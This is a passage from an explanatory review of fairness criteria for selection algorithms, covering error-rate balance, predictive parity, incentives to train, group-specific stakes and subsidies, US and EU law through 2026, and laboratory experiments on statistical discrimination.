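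Baumann and colleagues also applied their results to the Broward County records. They considered a court that thinks releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Without constraints, the court would detain everyone with a risk above 15%. If it had to achieve equal precision, it would detain white defendants with a risk above 27% and other defendants with a risk above 5%. The requirement would therefore make the court harsher towards the other defendants, the group that most advocates of fair algorithms want to protect.

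### What balance costs when the test is better for one group

Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, combine Coate and Loury's model of investment with the method of Hardt and colleagues. They prove that two groups with equal error rates and the same distribution of training costs end up with the same base rate. This follows from the investment condition, because equal error rates and equal stakes give both groups the same return. The result requires the groups to have the same cost distribution, which is why A and B keep different base rates under the common cut-off.

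Neither a single cut-off nor demographic parity gives the same guarantee. Under demographic parity, the groups can end up in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. To show how a single cut-off can fail, Komiyama and Shimao imagine a small minority whose members all score ten points higher, whether or not they have trained. An employer that sets one cut-off to suit the majority accepts nearly everyone in the minority, so its members have no reason to train.

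To estimate the effects, Komiyama and Shimao used data on 2,810 people, 2,028 of them white and 782 black, from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows young Americans into adulthood. They imagined a company that wants to hire people with a school grade average of at least 3.0 but cannot see their grades. The company predicts the grades from other school records, attitudes and location, all recorded in the people's late teens. Komiyama and Shimao used income differences in the survey to set the values of good and bad hires and of getting the job, and they spread training costs evenly over the same range in both groups. They built the prediction rule on two-thirds of the people and tested it on the rest.

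Several equilibria were possible, and the results are for the best one under each policy. Welfare is the company's profit plus what applicants gain, in dollars per applicant.

| Policy | Gap in base rates (percentage points) | Total welfare | Company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.8 | 2,338.6 | 1,614.3 |
| One cut-off | 8.8 | 2,304.7 | 1,596.9 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 | 2,411.2 | 1,564.8 |
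| Error-rate balance | 0 | 1,412.2 | 1,004.3 |

Error-rate balance removed the gap but reduced welfare by about 40%. The company bore about two-thirds of the loss, and applicants bore the rest. Demographic parity widened the gap while slightly raising welfare. Komiyama and Shimao explain that demographic parity can lead to a stricter cut-off for the advantaged group, which encourages more of that group to train if the original cut-off was lenient.

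The loss under error-rate balance arises because the company could predict white people's grades better than black people's, and it had to discard some of that accuracy to make the error rates match. This did not make the test more accurate for black applicants. White applicants who trained were then less likely to benefit, so fewer trained, and the company hired from a weaker pool using a less accurate test.

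These dollar figures are less certain than the proof. The test sample contained only about 260 black people, and only some of them had high grades, so the measured difference in accuracy is uncertain. The responses to hiring rules also come from the model, not from the people surveyed. Komiyama and Shimao say the results are not very sensitive to their settings as long as several equilibria exist, and they think cases where error-rate balance raises welfare are very unusual. But balance need not weaken anyone's incentive when the test is equally accurate for both groups, as in the running example, so the harm depends on how much the test's accuracy differs between them.

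For that reason, better data for the worse-measured group is worth more under error-rate balance than without it. The next table shows the running example as the test for B improves and the test for A keeps a separation of 1.68. The selector balances the error rates at the point with the strongest incentive.

| Separation between qualified and unqualified scores in B | TPR and FPR in both groups | Qualified in A | Qualified in B |
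|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 69% and 31% | about 320 | about 160 |
| 1.30 | 74% and 26% | about 400 | about 200 |
| 1.68 | 80% and 20% | 500 | 250 |

Improving B's test would add 90 qualified people without the requirement, all of them in B. With the requirement, it would add about 270, because the selector would no longer have to make its judgements of A less accurate.

The kind of data that would improve the test depends on why the test is worse. Komiyama and Shimao suggest that their rule fitted the majority better because the data included more white people. Adding black people to the sample, or fitting a separate rule for them, could help. If the recorded characteristics predict black students' grades less well, a larger sample will not help much, and the company needs a different kind of information, such as a work sample.

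### Group-specific rules in American law

United States law makes it difficult to equalise error rates with separate cut-offs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on those grounds in employment tests. A lottery for one race only would face the same objection. In admissions, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard makes cut-offs that differ by race hard to defend, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex.

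Discarding a test can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for discrimination. An employer can still measure error rates by group and look for a test that predicts performance well for everyone. It is less clear how far an employer may go in choosing a test for its effect on a particular group.

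The city feared a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. The usual check is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Like New York City's audits, the rule compares acceptance rates, not error rates, so it can raise false alarms and miss real gaps in error rates.

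| Group B, compared with rates of 80% and 20% in A | TPR | FPR | Accepted out of 1,000 | Ratio to A's 500 | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 80% | 20% | 350 | 0.70 | Fails |
| Accepts 125 qualified and 275 unqualified people | 50% | 37% | 400 | 0.80 | Passes |

In the second row, the return to investing in B is only about 1,300, but a regulator looking at the selection rates would have no reason to object.

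Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed them to give low priority to enforcing it. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI, which covers universities and other recipients of federal money. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued by the department's Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June 2026, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion would allow liability only where a practice suggests intentional discrimination, and would presume that tests and other selection procedures are related to the job. It also treats adopting a neutral policy to change the racial balance as discrimination.

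The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, have disputed it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. They argue that the Supreme Court has treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The disparate-impact provisions remain in the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue even if the government does not.

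The federal government is withdrawing the Guidelines in stages. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the government's personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, with limited consequences for private employers. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC has also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer defend a programme by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

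### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems for recruitment, admissions and credit scoring as high-risk and requires providers to examine the systems' data for bias and take steps to correct it. It does not specify which fairness criterion a system must satisfy or how large a difference in error rates is acceptable.

These duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for this class of high-risk system will apply from 2 December 2027. They were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. A system that follows an official standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers, but by October 2026 only one standard,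 on quality management, had appeared. Developers therefore do not know whether the standards will favour error rates, precision or something else.

The amendment makes error rates easier to measure. An auditor cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive. According to the law firm Steptoe, providers of high-risk systems may now process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers and other users of those systems may now do so too, but only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This permission still does not give auditors the true outcomes of rejected applicants.

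## Changing rewards or costs when base rates stay unequal

With equal error rates and equal rewards, half of A trains but only a quarter of B does, because training costs B's members twice as much. Precision is therefore also lower in B. No other cut-off on this test would give B a stronger incentive, so the remaining options are to change the reward for acceptance or the cost of training.

For half of B to qualify, the return would have to cover costs of up to 12,000. At rates of 80% and 20%, B's stakes would have to rise from 10,000 to 20,000. Halving B's training costs while keeping the return at 6,000 would have the same effect. Either way, B's two-by-two table becomes identical to A's, so error-rate balance and predictive parity both hold. The impossibility results don't rule this out because they apply only when base rates differ.

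Either change would also remove the employer's incentive to set a stricter cut-off for B. Suppose the employer accepts anyone at least 50% likely to be qualified. When 18% of B is qualified, its cut-off for B is 1.73. If B's stakes then double, 37% of the next intake trains, followed by 48% and 50% of the two after that. The employer voluntarily lowers the cut-off each time, until it reaches 0.84, the same as for A.

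### Setting different rewards for each group

Penn and Patty (2026) prove that adjusting the stakes can always reconcile the two criteria, however much the groups' costs differ, as long as the test gives the selector some information about each group. Their construction has two stages.

The first stage equalises the error rates by randomising, as in Hardt and colleagues' method. For each group, the selector picks a cut-off and accepts one share of the people above it and a smaller share of those below. Let ℓ be the share of a group's unqualified people who score below its cut-off, and m the share of its qualified people who do. The selector sets the FPR at ½ in both groups and the TPR at:

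½ + the smaller of the two groups' values of (ℓ − m) ÷ (2 × the larger of ℓ and 1 − ℓ)

Suppose the average scores of qualified and unqualified people are only 1 standard deviation apart in B, and the cut-offs are 0.84 for A and 0.50 for B. B then has the smaller value, 0.28, so the common TPR is 78%. To achieve these rates, the selector accepts everyone above the cut-off in B and 28% of those below it. In A, it accepts 87% of those above the cut-off and 41% of those below it.

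The second stage sets the stakes. The group in which more people would qualify without any reward gets stakes of zero, and the other group's stakes rise until its base rate matches. Zero stakes would be useless in the running example, where nobody trains without a reward, but the proof works equally well from any positive starting point. If A's stakes produce a base rate of π, B's must be:

r = (the sum for which a share π of B could qualify) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

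With the original test, that is 12,000 ÷ 0.6 = 20,000. A less accurate test requires larger stakes, because the rewards go less reliably to people who trained. The table gives the stakes that would make half of each group qualify.

| Test and method | TPR and FPR | Stakes in A | Stakes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good test, common cut-off | 80% and 20% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Worse test for B, strongest common incentive | 69% and 31% | 15,700 | 31,300 |
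| Worse test for B, Penn and Patty's construction | 78% and 50% | 21,700 | 43,300 |

Penn and Patty chose their construction to keep the proof simple and do not recommend it for any particular use. A selector applying the idea would do better to start from the error rates with the widest gap.

### Equal stakes and aligned incentives

Under this policy, the same decision has different consequences. Acceptance is worth 20,000 to a member of B and 10,000 to a member of A. Penn and Patty regard this as a form of unequal treatment in its own right and add two criteria to deal with it:

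- Equal stakes requires the difference between acceptance and rejection to be worth the same in every group.
- Aligned incentives requires each group's base rate to be at least as high as it would be if acceptance brought no reward.

The aligned-incentives condition prevents a selector from matching the groups' base rates by discouraging people from qualifying. It can always hold alongside error-rate balance and predictive parity. All three can hold with equal stakes only if the groups' cost distributions cross at a cost of zero or above, meaning that the same share of each group could qualify at that cost or less. Equal stakes and equal error rates give both groups the same return from qualifying, so their base rates can match only if that return equals a cost at which the distributions cross.

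Penn and Patty give three examples in which the costs of compliance, which corresponds to being qualified, follow normal distributions. People with costs below zero would comply even without a reward. The return to compliance is the stakes multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

| | Average cost (standard deviation), X and Y | Compliance without a reward, X and Y | Return, X and Y | Compliance with that return |
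|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal stakes** | 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | 0 and 1 | 50% in both |
| **Lifting up** | 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | 2 and 2 | 84% in both |
| **Levelling down** | 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | −2 and −2 | 16% in both |

In the unequal-stakes example, Y's costs follow the same curve as X's but are 1 higher, so Y's base rate will always be lower if the returns are equal. Giving Y a return of 1 and X a return of 0 closes the gap, but then members of X gain nothing from acceptance. Returns of 2 for Y and 1 for X would be more realistic and would bring both base rates to 84%. Since Y's return only has to be 1 higher than X's, the returns become proportionally more equal as both increase.

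The lifting-up example meets all four criteria. X's costs are more spread out, so X has more people who would comply without a reward but also more whose costs are very high. A return of 1 leads 69% of X and 50% of Y to comply, a return of 2 leads 84% of both, and a return of 3 leads 93% of X and 98% of Y. Penn and Patty point out that this result does not depend on a coincidence, because a small change in costs would move the point where the two rates cross without removing it. But the selector still has to find the right level of stakes, and if it raises them too far, Y complies more than X.

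In the levelling-down example, the distributions cross only at −2, so equal stakes require making acceptance worse for people than rejection. Compliant people are more likely to be accepted, so the rule penalises compliance, which falls from 50% to 16% in X and from 84% to 16% in Y. This outcome satisfies error-rate balance, predictive parity and equal stakes, but not aligned incentives. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer it, because a selector willing to use unequal stakes could instead leave Y's return at zero and give X a return of 2, which would raise compliance in X to 84% without lowering it in Y.

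In the running example, a smaller share of B than of A could qualify at any given cost between 0 and 24,000. Equal stakes can therefore equalise the base rates only if nobody trains or everybody does.

| Stakes in both groups | Base rate in A | Base rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 20,000 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 30,000 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 40,000 | 100% | 100% | None |

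Doubling everybody's reward doubles the gap, even though twice as many members of B train. The gap starts to close only after all of A has trained. A regulator who judged the policy by the gap alone might abandon it too early.

### Subsidising investment

Lowering B's costs would leave the reward for acceptance the same for everyone. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, Liu and colleagues study subsidies for becoming qualified, such as help with tuition at a top high school. These differ from subsidies for applying, which don't change the cost of training, and from subsidies for test preparation, which may raise scores without making anyone more qualified.

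They show that if a nearly perfect test exists, a large enough subsidy brings a single group's qualification rate to at least its previous equilibrium level from any starting rate that is not too extreme. With an imperfect test, lowering costs throughout the group creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate, but that equilibrium may be unstable, so the group may never settle there.

A subsidy for one group can also affect another when both face the same rule. In the earlier case of mirror-image groups, the selector could use a rule that was perfect for A or one that was perfect for B. It settled on A's rule, with base rates of 83% in A and 25% in B. Suppose a subsidy cuts B's costs by a quarter, so that they range from 0 to 18,000. There are now two stable outcomes:

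- under A's rule, 83% of A and 33% of B qualify
- under B's rule, 50% of A and 56% of B qualify

B gains in both cases, but A loses a lot if the selector switches to B's rule. The selector would have no reason to switch if it started from A's rule, so the subsidy alone might achieve only the increase from 25% to 33%.

Liu and colleagues also tried subsidies in their simulation with American credit scores. They varied the black group's average cost of investment and kept it at 0.6 for the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower costs generally raised the black group's final qualification rate, whether the lender used one rule for everyone or a separate rule for each group. But large subsidies reduced other groups' qualification rates. When the black group's average cost fell below 0.35, its own rate also began to fall. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, its rate cycled and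 never settled.

A likely reason is that a lender facing a highly qualified group becomes lenient, which weakens the incentive to qualify. The group's qualification rate then falls and the lender becomes stricter again. A fund that subsidises training should therefore track the selector's cut-off as well as the number of people who train.

### Steering groups with one reward

Before Penn and Patty's paper, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) asked in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* whether a selector could make groups equally qualified without changing the reward. They want the groups to have equal base rates, acceptance rates, error rates and predictive values after people have responded to the rule.

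They first show that this fails in a labour market where everyone earns the same wage and the test works equally well for both groups. Suppose one group either starts with lower skills or faces higher costs to improve them. Equal error rates require a common cut-off, which leaves that group less skilled. In Coate and Loury's model, if costs have no upper limit and are higher throughout one group, the only outcome that meets every requirement is one where nobody in either group qualifies. The employer can adjust only the cut-off, and cannot use it both to strengthen one group's incentive and to keep the error rates equal.

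An employer that assesses many skills has more to adjust, because it can choose how much weight each skill gets. Somerstep and colleagues assume that workers can improve some skills but not others. Workers improve a skill more if it has a larger weight, and less if improvement is costly. If improvement costs one group twice as much, the employer can give that group's improvable skills about twice the weight, so that both groups improve equally. This would normally make the groups' error rates unequal, but the employer can correct that by changing the weights on the fixed skills, which do not affect effort. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many such rules exist if there are enough skills of both kinds. In a simulation, their method almost eliminated the differences between groups in the data used to fit the rule, though some differences remained among new workers.

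They suggest that this could be useful where unequal treatment is illegal, since the groups end up with equal outcomes and equal error rates. But the weights differ by group, so two applicants with identical skills could have different chances of getting the job. If the groups are races or sexes, this faces much the same legal objection as separate cut-offs. The employer must also know how people will respond to each possible set of weights. Penn and Patty instead assume that differences in costs and test accuracy persist, and they explicitly set different stakes for each group.

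### What each policy would cost for B

The following policies all raise the number of qualified people in B from 250 to 500, assuming a cut-off of 0.84 and free applications.

| Policy | Who receives the money | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay accepted members of B an extra 10,000 | 500 accepted people, 100 of them unqualified | 5.0 million |
| Give everyone in B who trains 6,000 | 500 people who train | 3.0 million |
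| Pay half of each trained person's costs in B | 500 people who train | 1.5 million |

Raising the reward for acceptance costs the most because acceptance depends on a noisy test. An extra 10,000 for acceptance adds only 6,000 to the return on training, whereas a training grant of 6,000 adds the full amount. Paying half of people's training costs is cheaper still because people with lower costs receive less.

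To award the grants, someone must know who has trained, and the cheapest policy also requires knowing what each person spent. A college can confirm tuition fees but not the psychological and social burdens that Penn and Patty count as costs. It can also confirm enrolment more easily than learning. If a fund knew for certain who had become qualified, the employer could ask the fund instead of using the test.

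Penn and Patty concentrate on stakes for a similar reason: private costs may be impossible to observe or change, while institutions routinely adjust the consequences of their decisions. But a selector needs to know about costs to set the right stakes, because the formula includes the most that a given share of B would have to spend to qualify. If B's costs actually ranged up to 30,000, stakes of 20,000 would bring its base rate to only 40% and its precision to 73%. The selector could correct the stakes after seeing the results, but each correction would require another intake.

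An employer's willingness to pay for any of this depends on what a qualified worker is worth to it. Suppose it gains 25,000 from each good hire and loses 25,000 on each bad one. The change in B would replace 200 good hires and 150 bad ones with 400 good and 100 bad. The employer would gain 6.25 million, more than even the cost of the higher reward. But if it pays the extra 10,000 itself, a good hire from B earns it only 15,000 and a bad one costs it 35,000. It would then want applicants from B to be at least 70% likely to be qualified, compared with 50% for A, and would be tempted to raise B's cut-off again.

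A training grant does not create this problem, because the employer pays no more to hire from B than from A. But the people it helps may work for someone else, so a single employer may not recover the money. A government or an industry-wide fund would be a more natural source of funding. Jabbari and Wang's finding that a lender can narrow group differences cheaply over many rounds suggests that a patient selector might contribute, but in their model the benefit comes from accepting people, not from paying for their training.

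Raising the reward also makes gaming more attractive. Suppose an unqualified person can spend 4,000 on tricks that raise their chance of acceptance from 20% to 50%. If the reward is 10,000, the tricks are worth only 3,000, so nobody uses them. If it is 20,000, they are worth 6,000, so every untrained member of B uses them. Training is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 10,000, so 42% of B trains instead of 50%, and B's FPR rises to 50%. Halving training costs instead of doubling the reward would leave the tricks unprofitable.

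### Objections to unequal rewards

Members of A could reasonably complain about the higher reward for B. Someone in A whose training costs 4,000 can expect a net gain of 4,000, but would expect 12,000 with B's reward. Error-rate balance guarantees that a rule is envy free, as Patty and Penn define it, only if acceptance is worth the same in both groups. Subsidising B's training avoids envy in this narrow sense, because the definition assumes that people would keep their own costs if they changed groups. Members of A might still resent paying for the subsidy.

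Penn and Patty reply that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision. For example, means-tested benefits and some fines depend on a person's income. These precedents are useful, but they adjust to each person's circumstances, whereas group-specific stakes would give the higher reward even to a member of B whose training costs little. A larger reward for anyone from a poor family, whichever group they belong to, would be closer to these precedents.

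Penn and Patty also reply that equal stakes can have unequal results, as happens with A and B. They do not say which inequality is worse, and mathematics could not settle the question.

The selector could also raise the stakes with a penalty instead of a reward. Suppose it left the value of acceptance at 10,000 and fined rejected members of B 10,000. The gap between acceptance and rejection would again be 20,000, and half of B would train if everyone still had to take part. But someone who trained would expect 6,000 minus their costs, down from 8,000 minus their costs now, and someone who did not would expect to lose 6,000 instead of gaining 2,000. Everyone in B would be worse off, even though error-rate balance, predictive parity and aligned incentives would all hold. Job applicants could avoid the fine by not applying, but taxpayers choosing whether to comply with the law could not opt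 out so easily. Penn and Patty leave open whether rewards and penalties should count equally, and a regulator who allowed unequal stakes would need a rule about this.

Many selectors control only part of the stakes. A tax authority can set a fine and an employer can set a wage, but much of the value of a university place depends on what later employers will pay. Equal pay also does not create equal stakes if members of B expect barriers after they are hired. A job worth 10,000 to members of A might then be worth only 7,000 to members of B. Paying members of B 3,000 more would equalize the stakes, but it would look like unequal treatment.

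American law would prevent many selectors from trying this with groups defined by race or sex. Title VII covers pay as well as hiring, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loan terms as well as the decision to lend. Penn and Patty cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court required employers to justify neutral practices that have a disparate impact. They also read the case as accepting that disparate treatment may sometimes be a suitable remedy. That reading seems too generous, since the Court wrote that Title VII forbids discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority.

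Support based on the cause of a higher cost is easier to defend. If B's members pay more to train because they live further from a college, a travel grant for everyone who lives far from one would help many of them without using group membership. The grant would still carry some legal risk under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion if its purpose were to change the racial balance.

### What the selector is trying to achieve

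Someone also has to prevent selectors from using stakes to do harm. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty (2025) argue for judging algorithms by their designers' goals and their effects on behaviour as well as by their technical properties. According to their 2026 paper, that work shows that a designer with unlimited freedom to set stakes can push outcomes in any direction.

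*Classification in Equilibrium*, which they wrote a few months before the 2026 paper, holds the stakes fixed and examines which goals lead a selector to discourage compliance. In one example, 16% of people would comply without a reward. The most accurate rule that accepts high scores leads 91% to comply and classifies 85% of people correctly. A rule that accepts only very low scores reduces compliance to 7% but classifies 87% correctly, so a selector that cared only about accuracy would choose it.

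Penn and Patty identify two conditions on the selector's goals that together rule out this result. First, whether it accepts or rejects someone, the selector must never be better off if that person is unqualified. Second, for at least one type of person, qualified or unqualified, the correct decision must be at least as good for the selector as the wrong one. Maximizing accuracy fails the first condition, because a selector that rejects someone is better off if that person is unqualified. An employer that gains from good hires, loses from bad ones and is indifferent to the people it rejects meets both conditions. So does a selector that requires everyone it accepts to have at least a certain probability of being qualified.

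A regulator could protect aligned incentives by forbidding selectors to tune their rules for overall accuracy and asking them to use a minimum probability instead. It would not need to calculate how many people would qualify if there were no reward. This would not close the gap between A and B. With a minimum of 50%, the employer in the example still sets a stricter cut-off for B until B's rewards or costs change.

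## Checking the forecasts against observed behaviour

Every forecast for A and B assumes that people compare the cost of training with r × (TPR − FPR). Penn and Patty expect incentives to depend on the two error rates under many other assumptions about what people want, but this is still a claim about behaviour that an experiment could test.

A direct test would keep the reward for acceptance fixed, give randomly formed groups different error rates, tell people the rates and count how many invest. The experimenter would also set the costs. Suppose the stakes are 10,000 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12,000, as in group A. The investment condition then makes these predictions:

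| TPR and FPR | Share who should invest | What a comparison with the first row would test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | |
| 80% and 40% | 33% | Whether people take false positives into account |
| 90% and 30% | 50% | Whether only the gap between the rates matters |
| 47% and 4% | 36% | Whether a strict cut-off discourages training |

Charging a fee of 2,500 to apply would test the next step. People who have not invested in skills should apply when the false-positive rate is 40% but not when it is 20%.

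By the formula used earlier for audits, such an experiment would need only about 130 people per group to tell 50% from 33%, if each person makes one choice. No published experiment with this design has turned up. The existing studies vary quotas, subsidies, managers or the type of assessor, so each covers only some of the steps from knowing the rule to investing and applying.

### Changing the chances of acceptance at a fixed reward

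Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) came closest to a direct test in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*. They recruited 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne to play workers from the disadvantaged group in Coate and Loury's model, while a computer played the employers and the advantaged group. In each round, participants learned their cost of investing, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100 points, and decided whether to invest. They then took a simulated test whose result was pass, fail or unclear. The computer assigned them to a job worth either 150 or 50 points, so the better job was always worth 100 points more. With these numbers, the percentage of people who should invest equals the gap between the TPR and the FPR in percentage points.

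After ten rounds, the computer began to apply a quota that gave the better job to the same share of each group. It dropped the quota 15 rounds later, and the participants played ten more rounds. The instructions did not mention quotas or stereotypes, so for the participants, only their chance of getting the better job changed. Thirty people played each of the three versions of the game.

| What the quota should do to investment | Before the quota | During the quota | After the quota |
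|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise it permanently** | 10% predicted, 45% observed | 40% predicted, 51% observed | 40% predicted, 48% observed |
| **Raise it slightly while in force** | 10% predicted, 41% observed | 20% predicted, 36% observed | 10% predicted, 31% observed |
| **Lower it while in force** | 40% predicted, 59% observed | 20% predicted, 46% observed | 40% predicted, 48% observed |

People invested more than predicted in every case, but they did respond to the error rates. Before the quota, an investor had a 10% chance of the better job in the first two versions and a 40% chance in the third, while someone who had not invested had no chance. Investment averaged 43% when the chance was 10% and 59% when it was 40%, a difference of 16 points compared with the 30 the model predicts. If B's members also responded about half as strongly as forecast, raising their cut-off from 0.84 to 1.76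 would reduce the share who train from 25% to 21% or 22%, instead of the forecast 18%.

In the third version, the quota raised an investor's chance of the better job from 40% to 100%, but it also gave that job to roughly 70% of the people who had not invested. Anyone who looked only at the TPR would have found investing far more attractive than before, yet average investment fell from 59% to 46%. Feltovich and colleagues are cautious about this fall because investment tended to drift downwards over time, and they find no significant change once they allow for the drift. Either way, a 60-point rise in the TPR produced no detectable increase in investment, which is hard to explain unless people took the false positives into account.

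The results give less support to Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which a quota leaves the disadvantaged group less qualified than the other. *Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) had already reported that laboratory behaviour matched most features of the benign equilibrium, in which the stereotype disappears, but diverged from the patronizing one. Persistent overinvestment is a likely reason. If 46% of the disadvantaged group invests in the third version, the computer can meet the quota by accepting about 70% of non-investors instead of the predicted 80%. The gap between the acceptance rates of investors and non-investors is then about 30 points instead of 20, which strengthens the incentive to invest.

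Nobody knows whether people outside the laboratory would overinvest in the same way. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that participants may have been optimistic, tried to do what they thought the experimenters wanted, or reacted to the mere fact of a change. Investment rose at first after five of the six rule changes, but the increases tended to shrink. The model predicts that participants will switch sharply from investing to not investing at one particular cost. Participants were much less likely to invest when the cost was high, but they did not switch that sharply.

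This experiment tests how people decide whether to invest and how they learn a rule from experience. But all its human participants belonged to one group, so they could not compare their treatment with another group's. The quota also changed both error rates at once, and nobody had to decide whether to apply. If the true response is half the forecast, the direct test described above would need about 560 people per group instead of 130.

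### Whether identical groups come apart

Coate and Loury also predict that two groups with the same costs and the same test can settle at different qualification rates. Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, turned this idea into a classroom game in which students play employers, purple workers or green workers. Employers see a worker's colour and test result, but not whether the worker invested.

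Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005), in *Discrimination*, describe sessions that began with a hidden inequality. For the first ten rounds, investing cost green workers between $0 and $0.50 and purple workers between $0.50 and $1.00. After that, the range was $0 to $1.00 for everyone. In every session, green workers invested more and got more jobs than purple workers during the first ten rounds.

Outcomes then varied between sessions, and in one the gap lasted. Purple workers began to invest more as soon as their costs fell, but employers took about ten more rounds to respond because they could not see whether rejected workers had invested. Even then, green workers stayed ahead in both investment and hiring. Of the six employers, two hired green workers with bad test results but rejected purple workers with the same results, two favoured green workers when the results were mixed, and two seemed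 to ignore colour.

In another session, purple workers overtook green workers and stayed ahead. The new costs seemed low to purple workers and high to green workers, compared with what each group had faced before. The same reversal happened in a class. Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, a University of Virginia page about the game, says that outcomes in which colour has no effect are also common. A history of unequal costs can therefore leave a lasting gap between identical groups, but these games are no evidence that it usually will.

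A lasting gap is more likely when the groups compete for the same job. de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, ran a 50-round experiment with 144 students in Amsterdam. Workers were green or purple, and both colours had the same investment costs throughout, spread evenly from 0 to 100 points. A job was worth 150 points. A worker who invested had a 75% chance of a good test result, and one who didn't had a 25% chance. In half of the groups of players, each employer met one worker at a time. In the other half, each employer met a green and a purple worker and could hire at most one.

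Without competition, employers hired almost everyone with a good result and rarely hired anyone with a bad one. The return to investing was therefore about 150 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 75, and the model predicts that 75% of workers will invest. About 73% did, with no significant difference between the colours. This is the closest match between the investment condition and observed behaviour in any of these experiments. Together with the Australian results, it suggests that the forecasts are about right when the incentive is strong and too low when it is weak. If so, unequal error rates would produce a smaller gap in training than the models predict.

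When workers competed for a job, one colour soon fell behind. After a good test result, workers from the less favoured group were 26 percentage points less likely to be hired than workers from the other group, compared with 3 points without competition. Some gap was inevitable in both conditions, because de Haan and colleagues identified the less favoured group afterwards by its lower hiring rate. With competition, the gap grew to 32 points in the second half of the game. A small initial difference in investment was enough to start this divergence, since an employer with two equally good candidates has a reason to choose the one from the group that invests more.

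This hiring gap amounts to unequal error rates. Employers hired members of the less favoured group less often after a good result, which lowered the group's true positive rate by about 19 percentage points and its false positive rate by about 6. Under the investment condition, its members should then have invested less, and they did, though de Haan and colleagues call the difference modest. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the error rates, because employers chose them partly in response to how much each group invested.

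In the second half, 52% of the less favoured workers still invested, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would give up. De Haan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the 42% of employers who treated the colours alike when both candidates had good results. Doing so cost these employers only about 10% of what they could have earned in such cases. Once adjusted for these employers, the theory predicts that 40% of the less favoured workers will invest, which is still below the observed 52%.

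### Whether equal costs or temporary subsidies close the gap

Two groups with equal training costs should eventually reach the same base rate if they face the same error rates and stakes. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tested whether equal costs are enough when the groups have an unequal history. Their 268 participants, in 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine, played workers and employers. Purple workers' costs were three times as high as green workers' for the first ten rounds, then equal for ten. Employers then received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, which was removed for the last ten rounds. Everyone could see how often workers of each colour had invested and been hired so far.

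The subsidy was 200 tokens for ten rounds in one set of sessions, 900 tokens for ten rounds in another, and 200 tokens for twenty rounds in a third. With the 900-token subsidy, an employer gained by hiring a purple worker even if the worker had not invested. The table gives the share of green and purple workers who invested at each stage.

| Stage | Small subsidy, green and purple | Large subsidy, green and purple | Long subsidy, green and purple |
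|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher costs for purple workers** | 90% and 7% | 92% and 14% | 88% and 5% |
| **Equal costs** | 86% and 50% | 89% and 58% | 83% and 75% |
| **Subsidy for hiring purple workers** | 76% and 65% | 78% and 69% | 74% and 88% |
| **No subsidy** | 80% and 48% | 83% and 59% | 80% and 67% |

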